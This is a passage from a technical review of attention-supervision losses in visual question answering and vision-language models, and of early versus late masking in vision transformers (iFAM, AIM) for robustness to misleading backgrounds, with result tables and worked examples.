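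To correct this, Reich and Schultz described each object by its name, attributes and position so they could check the content. They then added or corrected the relevant objects in the training data and tested on questions where the detector had found everything. The table shows how many percentage points each loss added to UpDn's accuracy on questions with changed answers.

| Attention loss | Detected objects, matched by position | Corrected objects, matched by content |
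|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Loss on attention weights | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +6.3 |

Every loss worked better with corrected objects. Even the loss on attention weights, which had failed in the HINT experiments, now did better than HINT. Correcting the objects without any attention loss raised accuracy from 55.9% to 62.5%, a larger gain than any of the losses produced.

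The gains were also smaller when the target regions were less accurate. With corrected objects but targets chosen by position alone, the gain from VisFIS fell from 6.3 to 3.9 points, and HINT's fell from 1.6 to 0.9. This comparison changes only the targets, not the image features, so it is some evidence that the losses used the information in the annotations. But the less accurate targets still included most of the right objects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of HINT's remaining gain would survive with regions chosen at random.

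The improvement did not extend to every model or dataset. In LXMERT, HINT lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 67.7% even with corrected objects, and SCR left it almost unchanged. On VQA-HAT, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit. VisFIS raised the share of grounded answers there from 8.4% to 18.7%, but accuracy stayed at 28.6%. Reich and Schultz point out that relevant objects are harder to identify in this dataset because the available labels for its photographs name only 80 kinds of object and the questions often call for common sense.

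### Which parts of the negative result survive

None of the replies shows that human regions produced HINT's and SCR's gains on VQA-CP. Ying and colleagues found no benefit from either method in their own tests, and HINT made almost no difference on the grounding test. Shrestha and colleagues' main finding therefore stands, and so does their argument for including random regions in any such experiment.

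Later work also supports their broader suspicion of VQA-CP. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) applied the three-run test on VQA-CP and found that about 72% of UpDn's correct answers were not grounded. A higher VQA-CP score is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the right regions, whichever loss it was trained with.

The VisFIS results contradict the stronger claim that losses based on human regions work only as regularizers, because correct regions improved accuracy while random ones reduced it. However, the improvement came from a combination of losses, two of which don't train a map.

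Reich and Schultz also built a test that is much harder to pass without using the relevant objects. They kept each question but changed the object that determines its answer, for example by replacing "cat" with "dog" in the image features. UpDn's accuracy was 40.1% with the original features and 16.3% with the altered ones. In the altered test, only 3.7% of all answers were correct but not grounded. Training on corrected objects, with no attention loss, raised accuracy on this test to 64.4%. The training and the test both write correct object names into the features, which may have favored this method. Reich and Schultz did not run HINT, SCR or VisFIS on the altered test, so it remains unknown whether an attention loss would improve accuracy further once the input is correct.

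## Attention losses in vision-language models

UpDn computes one set of attention weights per question, but current vision-language models compute new weights at every layer for every word of the answer. Researchers must therefore choose which of these weights to use before training such a model's attention map.

### Where the map sits

An image encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small network converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches, the question and the answer as one sequence, usually in that order. At each layer, every attention head computes weights from the current word to everything before it. The weights on the patches form an attention map. Qwen3-VL 8B, which several of the studies below use, produces more than a thousand of these maps for every word.

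Such a map shows only the direct route from the image patches to the answer. The question words also attend to the patches, so an answer word can get image information from the question words without attending to the patches itself.

Vision-language models place most of their attention on text. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, measured the share of attention that the last word of the answer places on the image, averaged over layers. It was 10.9% in LLaVA-v1.5 and 2.3% in Qwen2.5-VL. Many attention losses rescale the image attention to sum to one, which discards its size, so a map can match its target perfectly while accounting for only about 2% of the word's attention.

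Attention weights are also a comparatively poor guide to which parts of an image these models use. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran removal and insertion tests on Qwen2.5-VL 3B in *Saliency-R1*. They scaled the likelihood of the model's original response so that the intact image scored 100 and a blank one 0. On captioned photographs, removing the 30% of pixels with the highest attention left a score of 73.5. Removing the top 30% according to a map of each patch's direct contribution to the output left 50.3, where a lower score is better. In the insertion test, where a higher score is better, attention scored 16.0 and the contribution map 45.2.

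Choosing the heads that attend most to the image does not solve this. In an experiment from *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), blocking the image attention of the 100 most image-focused heads hurt answers no more than doing the same to matched control heads.

### A loss on the last word of the answer

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki train the map with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

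attention loss = (1/L) Σₗ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qₗᵢ)

Here P is the target, i runs over the patches and l over the L layers. Qₗ is the attention from the last word of the answer at layer l, rescaled to sum to one in each head and then averaged over the heads. The full training loss is the usual next-word loss plus this term, with λ set to 1.

The loss is large if the map misses any part of the target. Suppose cells 1 and 2 of a four-cell image each have a target of 0.5. A map of (0.56, 0.19, 0.125, 0.125) has 75% of its attention on the target and a loss of 0.43. A map of (0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005) has 99% on the target but a loss of 1.62, because it puts only 1% on cell 2.

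The targets need no new annotation. In computer-drawn images, they come from the geometry. If the task is to count how often two lines cross, the target marks the patches with crossings. If the task is to tell whether a line connects two boxes, the target marks the patches along the line. In photographs, the target comes from an existing point at the center of the object or from the center line of its bounding box. Smoothing then spreads each target slightly over neighboring patches.

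The table gives accuracy in percent. "Answers only" means fine-tuning on the same data without the attention loss.

| Task | Model | Original model | Answers only | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count line crossings | LLaVA-v1.5 | 27.9 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| Count line crossings | Qwen2.5-VL | 47.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| Trace a line between boxes | LLaVA-v1.5 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Trace a line between boxes | Qwen2.5-VL | 49.6 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
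| Locate a red cell in a grid | LLaVA-v1.5 | 10.4 | 20.4 | 40.8 |
| Locate a red cell in a grid | Qwen2.5-VL | 6.1 | 28.6 | 44.9 |
| Locate an object in a photograph | LLaVA-v1.5 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| Locate an object in a photograph | Qwen2.5-VL | 16.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Draw a box around a described object (RefCOCO) | Qwen2.5-VL | 90.1 | 90.7 | 91.5 |

The gains over answer-only training are large except on RefCOCO, where the original model was already accurate. The largest gain, on the grid, is the least certain because nearly all the grid scores are multiples of 1/49, which suggests that the test had only 49 images. If so, Qwen2.5-VL's gain of 16 points is a difference of eight images.

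The target map unsurprisingly helps in tasks that ask for a location, since it is the answer in another form. In the counting task, the map adds the location of each crossing, which the label doesn't include. The benefit also carried over between datasets. After training on photographs, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the grid was 11.2% without the attention loss and 19.3% with it.

The choice of layers made a big difference. On line crossings, training the attention maps of all layers gave 70.2%, training only the last layer's maps gave 65.4%, and training those of layers 13 to 16 gave 63.0%, almost the same as no attention loss. Training five heads selected for their attention to the image and the target gave 64.8%.

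A more basic problem is that Esmaeilkhani and Latecki define the trained attention as starting from the last word of the answer. A language model uses the attention at each position to predict the next word, and later positions cannot influence earlier ones, so this attention can only help predict what comes after the answer. If the answer is the single word "3", the model has already generated it, and the map could match the target without contributing to the answer.

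The attention loss presumably helped through parameters and patch features that all positions share. Training LLaVA-v1.5 with the loss increased the average length of the patch feature vectors at the line crossings by 19% over the original model, while training without it increased the length by 5%.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki assume that higher attention on the target patches means those patches influence the answer more, but they did not test this by removing the patches. They also did not train with random targets, so the gains in accuracy could partly come from the extra loss itself rather than from the choice of targets.

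### Masks on cross-attention and patch vectors

Mahajan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models*, built a small model in which image and text do not share one sequence. The words receive image information only through added cross-attention layers, whose weights fall entirely on the image. This removes the route through unmonitored attention to patches elsewhere, though words can still pass on what they have already taken in. The targets are masks from SAM, the general-purpose segmentation model, and the loss is

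attention loss = −log [2 Σᵢ MᵢPᵢ / (Σᵢ Mᵢ + Σᵢ Pᵢ)]

where M is the mask and P the attention map. Because P sums to one, the denominator is fixed for a given mask. The loss therefore depends only on the share of attention inside the mask, and a map that puts everything on one patch of the object gets the best possible score.

*Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) describes this kind of collapse with a similar loss, which penalizes attention outside the signer's hands and face. The trained layers concentrated their attention on a few patches, and translation quality fell slightly, from 36.8 to 36.5 BLEURT. A KL loss, which requires attention across the whole target, raised it to 42.2.

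Mahajan and colleagues compared their model with the same architecture trained without the mask loss. Using the loss only in pretraining improved seven of nine scores. Accuracy on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, rose from 85.1% to 87.3%. Keeping the loss through the final stage of training made six of the nine scores worse than with no mask loss, and the score for extracting information from documents fell from 51 to 33. They did not try random masks or test what the answers depended on.

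Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, applied the loss to the patch vectors instead of the attention weights. Their map shows how closely the direction of each patch's final vector matches that of the vector the model uses to output a word such as "cat". The loss increases this similarity inside the object's mask and reduces it outside. In Qwen2.5-VL, the loss raised the map's overlap with RefCOCO masks from 66.2% to 73.4%, while training on answers alone raised it to 66.8%. POPE accuracy was 89.9% with the loss and 87.5% without.

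As they point out, the final patch vectors are not used to predict the next word, so this map, like the patch-feature map in the liver study, could match the mask perfectly without affecting any answer. Unlike in their earlier study, they tested the map's faithfulness, by replacing the highest-ranked patches, as many as the object covers, with an average patch vector. Accuracy at locating the described object fell from 91.8% to 77.4%, compared with 87.6% when they replaced the same number of random patches.

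The map therefore identifies patches that matter to the model. But the 91.8% accuracy is for the trained model, and they report no such test of the original model, so it is unclear whether the loss made the map more faithful. They also did not train with random masks.

### Regions found by editing the image

All these targets mark where the answer should come from. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, instead look for regions that models are sensitive to. Their method takes a question, an image and the correct answer, and searches for a mask in five steps:

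1. A segmentation model divides the image into candidate regions, about seven per image.
2. An image generator repaints each region in turn. A vision-language model, the judge, writes the instructions, listing what should and should not appear if the correct answer is to become false.
3. The judge then answers the question several times for each repainted image. The region whose repainting most reduces the share of correct answers joins the mask.
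4. The search repeats with the remaining regions until none reduces that share by more than a threshold.
5. Two judges, Qwen3-VL 32B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, each go through this search, and the final mask keeps only what both selected. Repainting this mask must still make both judges less likely to give the correct answer.

The method produced masks for 2,019 of 5,000 questions from NaturalBench, a set that is easy for people but hard for models. Jojic and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL 8B with an attention loss equal to the sum of squared differences between the mask and the attention weights from the answer word in the last layer.

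For comparison, the researchers gave three other models the question and the correct answer and asked them to draw boxes around the relevant region: VisCoT and MOLMO2, both trained on large sets of marked regions, and the much larger Qwen3-VL 235B. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, and each source's overlap with masks that the researchers drew by hand for 50 questions.

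| Source of regions | IoU with human masks | NaturalBench | MMVP | POPE | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | n/a | 82.3 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 68.3 |
| VisCoT | 0.20 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 87.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.38 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 66.7 |
| MOLMO2 | 0.63 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 69.2 |
| Image editing | 0.74 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 88.7 | 70.8 |

Only training with the edited-image regions or MOLMO2's boxes beat training without regions, and MOLMO2's boxes did so on just two of the four tests. The gains from the edited-image regions on MMVP and POPE were only about as large as the variation between runs.

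Poor regions did harm here, whereas random regions helped as much as human-marked ones in the 2020 experiments on visual question answering. This is some evidence that the content of the regions mattered. But the sources of the regions also differ in the shapes they produce, with exact outlines from the image-editing method and boxes from the others. Jojic and colleagues also did not test random regions.

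The form of their loss makes that control more important. Attention weights sum to at most one, so they cannot come close to matching a mask of ones. For a mask of 100 patches, the loss is 98.0 if the attention is spread evenly over the mask and at most 101 if it misses the mask entirely. Jojic and colleagues first set λ so that the attention loss was about a quarter of the answer loss, so improving the map could reduce the total loss by less than 1% of the answer loss. They then tuned λ separately for each source of regions. It is surprising that such a small term changed accuracy by up to 3.5 points.

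### Regions that models use and regions that people mark

Jojic and colleagues' masks show what two large models respond to, which may include a spurious cue, rather than what a person thinks should support the answer. The attention loss would then teach the smaller model to attend to that cue. The masks learned by Hong and colleagues' method carry the same risk. Requiring two judges to agree removes responses peculiar to one model but not those they share, and both judges came from the Qwen family.

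However, the regions also helped Gemma 3 4B, which is outside that family. Training with them raised its accuracy on NaturalBench from 74.3% to 77.8%, though the experiment did not include regions from any other source.

The repainting also affects which regions count as ones that models use. Its instructions are designed to make the correct answer false, so the method marks places where a change could alter the answer, even if nothing there supports the answer now. For a question about how many people were in a scene, it marked the background, where the generator could add people. For a question about whether a car cast a shadow, it marked the car and missed the shadow. A person would not draw either mask, although both are reasonable results of this test.

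The two kinds of target mostly coincided. The four sources rank in the same order by overlap with human masks as by accuracy on NaturalBench, POPE and BLINK. The edited-image regions may therefore have worked best because they came closest to what people would mark, rather than because they reflect what models use. The 50 hand-marked questions somewhat favor the method because it had found a region for every one. Jojic and colleagues did not train on human masks, so their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

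They also report only accuracy for the trained models. They could test faithfulness with their own procedure, by repainting the marked regions and some unmarked ones in the test images and checking whether the trained model's answers had come to depend more on the marked ones.

### Rewards for attention

Some recent methods train the attention map by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. Gong and colleagues reward a correct answer, the right format and a map that lies inside a human-drawn box. Their map traces how image information reaches the answer through the written reasoning. Its score is the share of the map inside the box, which is the same quantity as Rao and colleagues' energy measure.

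Pointing accuracy rose from 24.5% in the original Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 38.6%. But the same training without the map reward reached 32.6%, so the map reward accounts for less than half of the gain. The map reward also added 1.5 points to average accuracy on nine benchmarks. Rewarding plain attention weights worked better than no map reward but worse than the full method. Gong and colleagues call agreement with the boxes "faithfulness", but they ran their removal and insertion tests only before this training, to compare maps. They did not try boxes in the wrong places.

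*Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) combines reinforcement learning with a KL loss on attention at a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model. The loss applies only to responses with correct answers, because attention during a wrong answer may be a poor example to reinforce. Across three models, average accuracy was 2.5 to 3.1 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone. The only evidence that the attention loss caused this gain is the higher accuracy itself and the closer agreement between attention and the boxes.

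*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) repeats both methods on Qwen3-VL 8B and compares them with its own method, which takes target regions from the model's reasoning. The table gives mean scores over 25 benchmarks.

| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, the starting point for the rest | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no attention reward | 63.5 |
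| Gong and colleagues' map reward | 63.6 |
| Hu and colleagues' attention loss | 62.9 |
| Reward for regions named in the reasoning | 64.3 |
| Reward for a fixed rectangle in the center | 63.4 |
| Reward for objects named in the question | 63.3 |

Gong and colleagues' map reward added almost nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning here. Hu and colleagues' method is harder to judge, because Berger and colleagues ran it in separate software and on different training data from the original. In that software, reinforcement learning alone made the model slightly worse. Adding the attention loss raised the score on tests with natural images by 2.5 points over reinforcement learning alone, but part of that gain came from preventing the decline.

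### Regions named in the model's own reasoning

Berger and colleagues object that a fixed target region prescribes one way of reaching the answer when others may work as well. They split the model's written reasoning into steps and keep those that describe the image. Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a phrase, then draws boxes around whatever each step mentions. The reward for a step is

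mean attention inside the boxes / highest attention on any patch

They take the attention from two heads in layer 22, chosen because this score best predicted correct answers in the original model.

The model can earn this reward by changing its attention or by writing about regions that already receive attention. After training, its responses averaged 150 tokens, down from 230, and referred to larger regions. To separate the two effects, Berger and colleagues ran the versions of the model from before and after training on the same 200 pieces of reasoning. With the text fixed, the share of attention inside the named regions stayed at 46.2% in the two heads used for the reward. Averaged over all heads in the layer, it rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, a small but statistically significant increase. The model had therefore mainly changed its text to fit its existing attention.

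A model rewarded for agreement between its reasoning and its attention map can increase the reward by changing its text. The text is the easiest thing to change, since training acts directly on the probability of each word. A loss with a fixed mask does not allow this, because the mask stays the same whatever the model writes. Better agreement between reasoning and map may still help a reader, but here it is weak evidence that the model learned to use the image differently.

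Berger and colleagues also found that, in four vision-language models, patches on the border of the image received 1.2 to 1.5 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. The patch that received the most attention was always in a corner. The regions that people had marked as relevant were mostly away from the border, so any reward that shifts attention inward could improve agreement with them, regardless of the question.

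Rewarding attention to the fixed central rectangle scored no better than reinforcement learning without an attention reward, so a general shift toward the center does not explain the gain from the named regions. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a random-region control, although a central rectangle often contains the relevant object. Rewarding attention to objects named in the question gave no gain either.

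Because of the border bias, the reward can also rise without more attention to the named region. Suppose a corner patch has 0.6 of the attention and four other patches have 0.1 each, one of them inside the box. The reward is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. If 0.3 moves from the corner to another of these patches on the border, the reward rises to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, although the attention inside the box is unchanged. Something like this seems to have happened in the two trained heads, where attention moved from the corners mostly to the rest of the border.

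When Berger and colleagues closed this loophole by dividing by the average attention instead of the highest, the mean score was 63.2 and the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared. Flattening the corner peaks cannot fully explain the original gain, because the model could have done the same with the central rectangle. The gain is under one point, and the error bars cover the choice of test questions but not differences between training runs. Berger and colleagues did not test whether removing or altering the named regions changed the answers.

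### Attention that moves without control of the output

Robot-control models provide a more direct test of whether moving attention changes what a model relies on. These models produce an action from a camera image and a written instruction. They often learn to infer the task from the scene and ignore the instruction, much as UpDn infers the answer from the question and ignores the image. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes an attempt to correct this by penalizing attention from the action to the image. The penalty raised the instruction's share of the attention above 90% in every model.

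The attention loss worked in versions of the model SmolVLA, though less well than removing task-revealing cues from the image features. It failed in two other models, π₀ and π₀.₅. The loss, which had no human-marked target, changed their attention as intended, but their decisions still relied largely on the same information as before, and the instruction did not reliably control the action. The remaining attention to the image may have been enough to identify the task, or the instruction's own vectors may already have contained information from the image.

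## Vision transformers that cannot use what lies outside the map

Training can alter a model's attention map while its predictions stay much the same. Some recent designs therefore make the map control which parts of the image the network can use. How much control it has depends on whether the network applies the map before or after its layers mix information from different parts of the image.

### A perfect map over a decision based on water

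Suppose an image has two patches, one showing a bird and the other its surroundings. The bird provides evidence b for the answer "waterbird". The surroundings provide evidence w, which is 1 for water and −1 for land. An earlier layer has mixed some of the surroundings into the bird patch, which now holds (b, 0.4w). The last layer puts all its attention on that patch and computes

score = b + 5 × 0.4w = b + 2w

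With b = 1, the score is 3 on water and −1 on land. If a positive score means "waterbird", the same bird is classified as a waterbird on water but not on land, even though the attention map is identical in both cases. Without the mixing, the bird patch would hold (b, 0) and the score would be 1 on either background.

This map gets a perfect score on every measure of agreement. An attention loss on it is already at its minimum, so the loss does nothing to undo the mixing. Deleting the water patch just before the last layer changes nothing, because that patch already has no weight. The patch has to be deleted before the two patches exchange information. The part routing in the bird-keypoint model has the same limitation, since it acts on patch vectors that are already mixed.

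### Masking before and after the mixing

In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) measured how much the mixing matters in real networks. They trained classifiers on the 200 bird species in CUB and tested them on the same birds pasted onto other backgrounds. Early masking blacks out the background in the image. Late masking lets the network process the whole image and then sets the features at background locations to zero. The masks came from a segmentation network trained on human-drawn bird masks. The table gives percent accuracy on the changed backgrounds after fine-tuning.

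| Network and what its classifier reads | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| ViT-B, patch vectors | 67.7 | 84.5 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B, patch vectors and classification token | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

The classification token gathers information from the whole image, so the last row overstates the mixing within the patches. When the transformer's classifier used only patch vectors, late masking came within 4.7 points of early masking. In the convolutional network, late masking gave only a fifth of the gain from early masking. Moving the mask one stage earlier in a smaller ConvNeXt raised accuracy from 77.2% to 81.2%, and masking the image raised it to 88.0%.

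The gap grew with fine-tuning. When Aniraj and colleagues kept ConvNeXt-B's pretrained features fixed and trained only the final classifier, late masking reached 78.0% and early masking 80.1%. With fixed patch vectors in the transformer, late masking did better, at 71.6% against 66.4%. The gap may have grown because fine-tuning on photographs whose backgrounds predict the species trains the earlier layers to carry background information into the bird's features. But fine-tuning also lets a network adapt to blacked-out images, which would favor early masking, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

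### Selecting regions and blocking the rest

An early mask has to come from somewhere, and drawing or predicting one usually requires human annotation. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, instead let the network learn which regions to keep. Their method, iFAM, uses two transformers:

1. The first transformer processes the whole image. An existing part-discovery method, PDiscoFormer, learns a prototype vector for each of K object parts and divides every patch's weight among the parts and a background region.
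2. iFAM rounds these weights, so that each patch belongs to exactly one region, and merges the K parts into a single binary mask s. Patches with s = 1 stay and background patches have s = 0.
3. The second transformer starts again from the original image. In every layer, it can exchange information only among the selected patches.
4. The second transformer predicts the class.

The blocking in step 3 adds a matrix M to the usual attention calculation:

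attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √D + M) V

Here QKᵀ / √D holds the score for every pair of patches, and V holds the information that the patches pass on. The entry Mᵢⱼ is −∞ if either patch i or patch j is outside the mask, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a bird patch has scores of 2 and 1 for two bird patches and 3 for a water patch. Ordinary attention gives them weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Adding −∞ to the water score makes the weights 0.73, 0.27 and exactly 0. Because the mask applies from the first layer on, the bird patch in the opening example would never receive 0.4w, and its score would stay at 1.

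iFAM trains the two transformers together. Rounding would block training, as a hard threshold would in GAIN, so iFAM makes predictions with the rounded mask but computes gradients as if the weights were still soft. It also drops discovered parts at random during training, with probability 0.3, so that the second transformer cannot depend on a single part. The class labels guide the selection, along with some general assumptions about parts, such as that background tends to lie near the image border.

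### Results with changed backgrounds

Aniraj and colleagues compared iFAM with PDiscoFormer alone, which applies soft part maps to late features. They tried several numbers of parts, and the table shows each method's best result. "Ordinary" is the better of two classifiers built on the same kind of pretrained transformer. The last column gives results for inputs masked with human masks or boxes, or with a segmentation network trained on such masks. All figures are percentages.

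| Test | Ordinary | PDiscoFormer | iFAM | Human annotation, early mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 95.8 | 87.4 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy | 76.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | n/a |
| CUB species on new backgrounds, accuracy | 76.6 | 76.8 | 86.2 | 88.8 |
| Collapsed lungs, worst-group AUC | 54.3 | 48.1 | 65.9 | 72.0 |

In this version of Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds appear in their usual habitat. In the second test, most training photographs of dogs are outdoors and all the test photographs are indoors. In the X-ray test, the spurious cue is the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and the worst group contains only images without the tube.

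iFAM beats an ordinary classifier by only 1.2 points on Waterbirds, where the pretrained transformer was already robust, but by almost 10 points on the 200 species. On the original CUB photographs, iFAM was slightly less accurate, scoring between 90.1% and 90.6%, compared with 91.6% for the best ordinary classifier. On a set of ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds, switching from same-class backgrounds to random ones lowered iFAM's accuracy by 2.4 points and an ordinary transformer's by 6.0.

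Ablations show that most of the improvement comes from masking early. Removing the second transformer lowered accuracy on the relocated CUB birds from 86.1% to 76.0%, while replacing binary masks with soft ones lowered it only to 85.7%. The guarantee still requires binary masks, because a soft mask gives every patch some influence.

iFAM's masks did not have to match the birds especially closely. With 4 parts, their IoU with the human masks on the new backgrounds was 63.7%, and with 16 parts it was 70.2%. Accuracy was 86.1% and 86.2%.

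### AIM's masks inside a convolutional network

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, also learn binary masks from class labels, but they apply them to the feature maps of a convolutional network. The network first processes the image as usual. AIM then works back from the last stage toward earlier, more detailed ones. At each stage, a small network predicts a mask from the features and multiplies it with a processed copy of them:

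O = T(S(x)) ⊙ B

S(x) is the stage's output for image x, T is the extra processing and B is the binary mask. AIM enlarges the masked features from later stages to the size of the earlier ones, adds them together and classifies the sum. Each stage also has its own classification loss. For datasets with misleading backgrounds, another loss pushes the share of open cells toward a target, which starts at 100% and falls during training to a value such as 25% or 35%.

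AIM uses late masking, since the features in an open cell come from a network that has processed the whole image. Alshami and colleagues describe the result as "what you see causes what you get", which is right in that a closed cell adds nothing directly to the sum. But in the opening example, AIM's mask would keep (b, 0.4w), and the score would still fall from 3 to −1 when the water became land.

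They also tried placing the masks between the stages of the original network, so that each stage passed on only the selected cells. This would have limited the mixing more, but the network trained badly. With masks after three stages, accuracy on CUB was 72.8%, against 88.8% for the standard design, and the masks stayed almost fully open.

AIM nevertheless greatly improved accuracy on some images with misleading backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after adding AIM, using the best reported variant for each network. The Waterbirds figures are for the worst group. In TravelingBirds, each of the 200 species appears in one kind of scene during training and in random scenes during testing.

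| Network | Waterbirds-100 | Waterbirds-95 | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 39.6 → 78.1 | 81.6 → 92.7 | 59.5 → 77.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 41.3 → 52.2 | 71.1 → 77.3 | 50.2 → 65.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 36.5 → 38.8 | 77.6 → 82.4 | 19.5 → 45.1 |

The gain of almost 39 points on Waterbirds-100, where bird and habitat always match in training, occurred only with ConvNeXt. With ResNet-50, AIM's result varied by about 9 points between runs, and the other AIM variant scored slightly below ordinary training. The supplement to *AIM* lists 56.7% for Petryk and colleagues' CLIP-guided method, compared with 52.2% for AIM with ResNet-50.

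Part of the improvement may not depend on masking. On Waterbirds-95, the versions with masks inside the network scored 85.6% and 87.4%, above the ordinary ConvNeXt, even though every cell was open. These scores varied by about 4 points between runs, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that comparison with an unmodified network overstates the masks' contribution.

Agreement with the bird was a poor predictor of how well AIM worked. The supplement also varies the target share of open cells on Waterbirds-95. EPG is again the share of positive attribution that falls on the bird.

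| ConvNeXt-tiny | Worst-group accuracy | EPG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.6 | 63.5 |
| AIM, 40% open | 90.7 | 41.7 |
| AIM, 25% open | 91.7 | 74.2 |
| AIM, 10% open | 92.2 | 84.3 |

With 40% of the cells open, accuracy rose by 11 points even though the map moved off the bird. Closing more cells doubled the EPG but added only 1.5 points of accuracy. In a user study, 107 people judged which map focused better on the main object, and they preferred AIM's Grad-CAM maps to the ordinary network's in 70.7% of comparisons. The study therefore also measured agreement.

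iFAM's higher scores on Waterbirds do not by themselves show that early masking is better, because it starts from a much stronger pretrained network. The ordinary transformer in its comparison already scored 95.8% on the 95% version, above the best result with AIM. The tests that change only the position of the mask are better evidence.

### When the choice of region depends on the background

iFAM guarantees that, once it has selected a region, nothing outside can affect the prediction. Someone could repaint all the unselected patches and, as long as the selection stayed the same, the second transformer would return exactly the same answer. But the first transformer sees the whole image, and repainting the background can change what it selects.

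On CUB with eight parts, iFAM's accuracy was 90.4% on the original photographs and 86.2% with new backgrounds. The birds are the same in both sets, so if iFAM had selected only the same bird patches each time, the second transformer would have received almost the same input. Most of the 4.2-point drop must therefore come from changes in which patches were selected, including some from the background. Aniraj and colleagues found that the first transformer often misclassified objects in the new backgrounds as bird parts. Removing patches whose features were unusually far from their part's prototype raised the IoU from 68.6% to 72.4% and accuracy to 86.9%.

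A selection can also carry information about the background without including any background patches. Suppose a bird fills four patches, and the first transformer selects all four when the bird is on water but only three when it is on land. The second transformer can then infer the habitat from the number of patches. Every selected patch is on the bird, so pointing accuracy and EPG are still perfect.

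*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case of this problem. In L2X, an existing method, a selector and a predictor trained together classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel per image, which contains far too little information to identify a digit. The selector had recognized the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the predictor had learned to decode it.

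*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives the condition that rules out such codes, which is that the probability of making a given selection must depend only on the values inside it. If two images are identical within a region, the selector must be equally likely to choose that region in both. In one example that breaks this condition, an input has two features, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The selector reveals the first feature when both are 1, the second when exactly one is 1, and neither when both are 0. The predictor can then always get the sum from which feature, if any, was revealed, although the value of one feature alone would not determine it.

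iFAM's selector does not have to meet this condition, and neither do AIM's mask predictors. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a method that does meet it by revealing features in steps. Each choice may depend only on what previous steps have revealed, and the method cannot take back a feature once it has revealed it. The first choice has to follow the same rule for every input. For photographs, that would mean starting the search without knowing where the bird is.

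iFAM makes an arbitrary code harder to learn in two ways. It requires the selected regions to form coherent parts with similar features across images, and it randomly removes parts during training, which makes any code in their outline less reliable. When Aniraj and colleagues used a single selected region without the part-shaping losses, worst-group accuracy on cats and dogs fell from 88.6% to 79.1%. This result supports the design but does not measure how much information the outline carries.

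A mask's outline can give information about the class even when nobody trained it to do so. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* gives the example of a task in which the class is the side of the image on which an object lies, so a mask over the object reveals the answer through its position alone. A bird's silhouette likewise gives clues to its species. Those clues may be good evidence, but a prediction that uses them depends on more than the visible pixels.

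Jethani and colleagues' test for this, EVAL-X, trains a separate classifier on randomly chosen parts of each input and then gives it the parts that the selector chose. This classifier has had no chance to learn the selector's code. If it does much worse than the original predictor, the original was probably using which parts were chosen as well as their content. Neither the iFAM nor the AIM experiments include this test.

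### Cues inside the selected region

The second transformer can still use a spurious cue inside the region, as the camera view remained available inside the masks on chest X-rays. Patches along a bird's outline can also contain some of the surrounding water.

The cat and dog experiment shows how a cue can enter the selected region. Even with two parts, iFAM assigned one to objects that often appear near the animals. With eight parts, one covered indoor furnishings, which predict "cat" in the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 78.8%, below the 83.6% for PDiscoFormer with the same number of parts in the main comparison. Blocking more of the image therefore did not help when the selected region included the cue.

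A user can find such a part by looking at a few masks and then remove it from every image. This raised iFAM's accuracy to 81.7%. In the X-ray experiment, removing a part that covered the center of the chest, where tubes are common, raised the worst-group AUC from 65.9% to 67.3% but lowered the average AUC from 92.1% to 90.6%. The correction works because the second transformer cannot recover the removed region from the remaining patches, but the user still has to recognize that the part is a problem.

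### What human masks would add

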